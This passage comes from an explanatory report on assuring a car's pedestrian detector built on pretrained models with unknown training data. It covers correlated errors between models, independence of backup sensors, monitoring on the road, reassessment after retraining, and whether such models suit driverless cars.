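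Among the pairs built on CLIP, those that kept its features frozen failed together more than those that retrained every layer. Freezing also produced the most joint failures in a language experiment, although that experiment compared groups of texts because its tasks shared no individual texts. Retraining every layer may therefore make two detectors built on the same backbone somewhat more independent.

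Combining models seems to help more when they have different pretraining data than when they have different designs. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 image models and found that their errors overlapped least when they had learned from different datasets. A ResNet-50 with 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet and ALIGN, a model trained on captioned images, with 75.5%, reached 83.4% when combined. *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022) reports that fine-tuning one pretrained language model several times with different random seeds usually produces little variety.

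Larger studies of language models show that using models from different suppliers does not guarantee different errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined cases in which two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. On a test with three wrong options per question, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The figure was 97% for two related Llama models and 99.87% for a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection. When both models were wrong, more accurate models were also more likely to choose the same answer, even if they came from different companies.

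Shared origin can't explain all the errors that models have in common. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that when models estimated quantities, errors were not distinguishably more correlated within a model family than otherwise. Some questions mislead most models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. The best single model scored 90.5%.

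*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) aimed to measure how far models that share a pretrained network fail together. For those models, however, it compared average performance on different tasks, which doesn't show whether two detectors miss the same person. None of these studies compares pedestrian detectors that share pretrained weights with detectors that don't, so the firm has to count the people both of its own detectors miss.

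A sensor that works on a different physical principle is probably a better second channel than another camera network, but sensors of different types can still share a weakness. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, may both fail to recognise a stationary object because their software struggles to separate it from the background. The software therefore needs to be different too. NASA took this approach with the Space Shuttle, which had four computers running the same program and a fifth running independently written software (*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, 2025).

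Channels can also lose their independence when engineers connect them. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a car in which a safety layer checks the output of neural networks. When that layer uses lane positions from the networks, its designers can no longer assume that it is free of faults, and the safety guarantee depends on a further independence condition. In the firm's car, a lidar channel that used features from the camera's backbone could have the same bias as the camera channel.

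### Training on known data

The firm could avoid the unknown pretraining data by training a detector from scratch on images it can inspect. It would then have a complete data log and could search all the images for accidental correlations. But its own images can contain such correlations too, for example when one supplier provides most of the night images with people in them. Bommasani and colleagues' result also suggests that a network trained only on a narrow dataset may learn more of that dataset's peculiarities.

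The loss in accuracy depends largely on how many images the firm has, because pretraining helps most when labelled data are scarce. The loss can be small. *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora* (2022) found that language models pretrained only on the text of their own task reached similar accuracy to models pretrained on large general collections, but made different mistakes. Text classification is very different from detecting pedestrians, however, so the firm would have to measure the loss for its own detector.

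A detector trained from scratch may be most useful as the second channel, where it can help without being the best detector available. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues raised the accuracy of a strong image model from 82.9% to as much as 86.7% by adding only weaker models trained in different ways. Combining models that make different mistakes doesn't always help, though. Combining the two kinds of language model brought no significant gain over combining two of the same kind.

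### Monitoring with a planned response

Some biases will appear only once the product is in use. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) derives monitors from the safety case. For each assumption in the case, engineers identify changes that would make it false and choose something measurable that would reveal them. For example, if the case assumes that the car meets a certain kind of object once in ten hours, counting these encounters can reveal an increase.

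A detector's mistakes are harder to notice on the road because nobody labels the images. Picardi and colleagues suggest checking the detector against physical laws and other sensors. A pedestrian can't vanish between two frames, so a track that suddenly ends suggests that the detector missed someone. But this check can't reveal a person the detector never found, because that person has no track. Comparing the camera with lidar can reveal them if the lidar detects them.

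Suppose the firm's cars pass 500,000 pedestrians a day and an unknown bias makes the camera miss one in 10,000. If the lidar detects 90% of the 50 people the camera misses each day, the firm will record about 45 disagreements in one day, which is plenty for an investigation. Both sensors miss the other five people, so monitoring fails to record the same people that redundancy fails to protect.

Another kind of monitor learns from the detector's past mistakes. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) describes one that predicts whether a detector has missed at least one person in an image. This differs from flagging unfamiliar images, because a detector can miss someone in an ordinary scene. But the monitor needs labelled examples of misses, so it may overlook kinds of misses that those examples don't include.

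A monitor protects people only if the firm has decided in advance what each alarm will trigger. When the sensors disagree, the car might brake gently at once. If disagreements cluster at one type of junction, the firm might exclude such junctions the same day, then collect images for retraining. Picardi and colleagues also recommend watching for warning signs such as frequent emergency stops, but acknowledge that engineers have no guidance yet on whether to collect new data, label a new subgroup or restrict the system.

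### Transfer assurance

Retraining creates a new model, and even a small change in the data can affect its behaviour unpredictably. Under current practice, the firm would have to repeat the whole assessment. Picardi and colleagues propose transfer assurance, in which engineers analyse what a change affects, keep the unaffected parts of the safety case and redo the rest. The idea comes from transfer learning.

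The table applies this idea to the pedestrian detector.

| Part of the safety case | The firm retrains the head | The firm replaces the backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards, limits and operating conditions | Stands | Stands |
| Records of existing street images | Stand; new images need their own | Stand |
| Test results | Repeat | Repeat |
| Searches for bias | Repeat, starting with known problems | Start again, and include the old problems |
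| Joint misses with the second sensor | Measure again | Measure again |
| Monitors | Check the thresholds | Check the thresholds and the assumptions behind them |

Picardi and colleagues suggest that the frozen parts of a model may need no new assurance work, but that seems too lenient where bias is concerned. A frozen backbone may respond to zebra crossings in a way that the old head doesn't use but a new head does. Tests with the old head then can't show that the response is still harmless, even though the backbone hasn't changed. Picardi and colleagues themselves say that they have no strategy yet for assuring part of an incrementally trained model.

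The firm also has to know when the model has changed. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that suppliers may update the models they host without notice, so a customer can't freeze the version it assessed. A downloaded backbone avoids this problem if the firm keeps a fixed copy and treats any replacement as a change to the product.

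### Recording doubts and estimating confidence

Writing to persuade an assessor can make people overlook contrary evidence. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely approve a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues report that Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that building a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

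One way to answer the objection is to record the doubts next to the claims. The entries below use invented results to show what such a record might contain.

| Doubt | What the firm did | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The detector may rely on something in the background | Varied 12 features in 300 scenes each; no answer changed | Features outside the 12, and effects in fewer than about 1% of scenes |
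| Camera and lidar may miss the same people | Tested 30,000 pedestrians; no joint misses | People and places absent from the test |
| The fog sensor may fail | Added a self-check at every start | Failures during a journey |

Lee and colleagues describe tools that keep successive versions of a safety case and let independent assessors check them. The assessors could then see whether the firm resolved a doubt or merely deleted it.

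Rough probabilities can help engineers decide which doubts deserve more work. If the firm is 95% confident in each of its six claims and the doubts are independent, the probability that all six hold is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. Even if the doubts aren't independent, the probability is at least 100% − 6 × 5% = 70%. These figures reflect the engineers' judgement and don't measure the system's accident rate.

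Two lines of evidence for the same safety claim can miss the same bias. Suppose paired-scene tests and road monitoring would each miss a dangerous bias 10% of the time. If their misses were independent, both would miss it 1% of the time. But if the same engineers chose the test features and the monitors from one list of suspected biases, both could miss a bias that isn't on the list. Having a second team look for biases without seeing the list may add more confidence than repeating the same tests.

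### Whether unknown data should rule out critical uses

The case for excluding such models is that no one can predict what they will do outside the tests. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, compares a neural network to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. The program may pass 120 tests, but the next answer could still be wrong, because nobody has a theory of the table simple enough to prove anything about the untested entries. Feakins and colleagues' emphasis on careful decisions throughout development also supports excluding them, since the firm can't show how the laboratory made its decisions. Hu and Prakash note that machine learning in aviation is restricted to less critical systems because it is hard to explain how a model works.

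Tests can sometimes support a prediction, so Worden's argument goes too far if it rules this out. If 3,000 multiplications chosen at random from those that users actually request are all correct, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of such requests will fail, even without a theory of the table. Medicine relies on similar reasoning for drugs that work for reasons nobody fully understands. This evidence is useful only if the test resembles actual use and the acceptable failure rate is high enough to measure.

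The second limit is severe for driverless cars. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that proving directly that a car is safer than a human driver would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images and cost at least €1.16 trillion, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. If two independent subsystems shared the task, about 52 million images would be enough in the most favourable case. A correlation of only 0.01 between their errors would raise this to about 37 billion. At that level of safety, the possibility that two subsystems share an unknown bias is a strong reason not to use a model.

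Evidence about the whole system can be enough when something else limits the consequences of a network's mistake. Worden also accepts this, and argues that a safety case for a neural network must rest on an outer device that can veto its output. If an emergency braking system misses a pedestrian, an attentive driver can still brake, as in a car without the system. A separate radar check can prevent much unnecessary braking. The firm would still have to show that drivers don't become less attentive because they trust the system.

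A detector with unknown pretraining data could therefore be acceptable as a driver's aid but not as the only means of finding pedestrians in a driverless car. A general ban on models with unknown data would exclude both uses, while approval based on a good average test score could allow both. A better basis for the decision is what happens when the detector misses someone, and whether the firm has measured how often the backup misses the same person.
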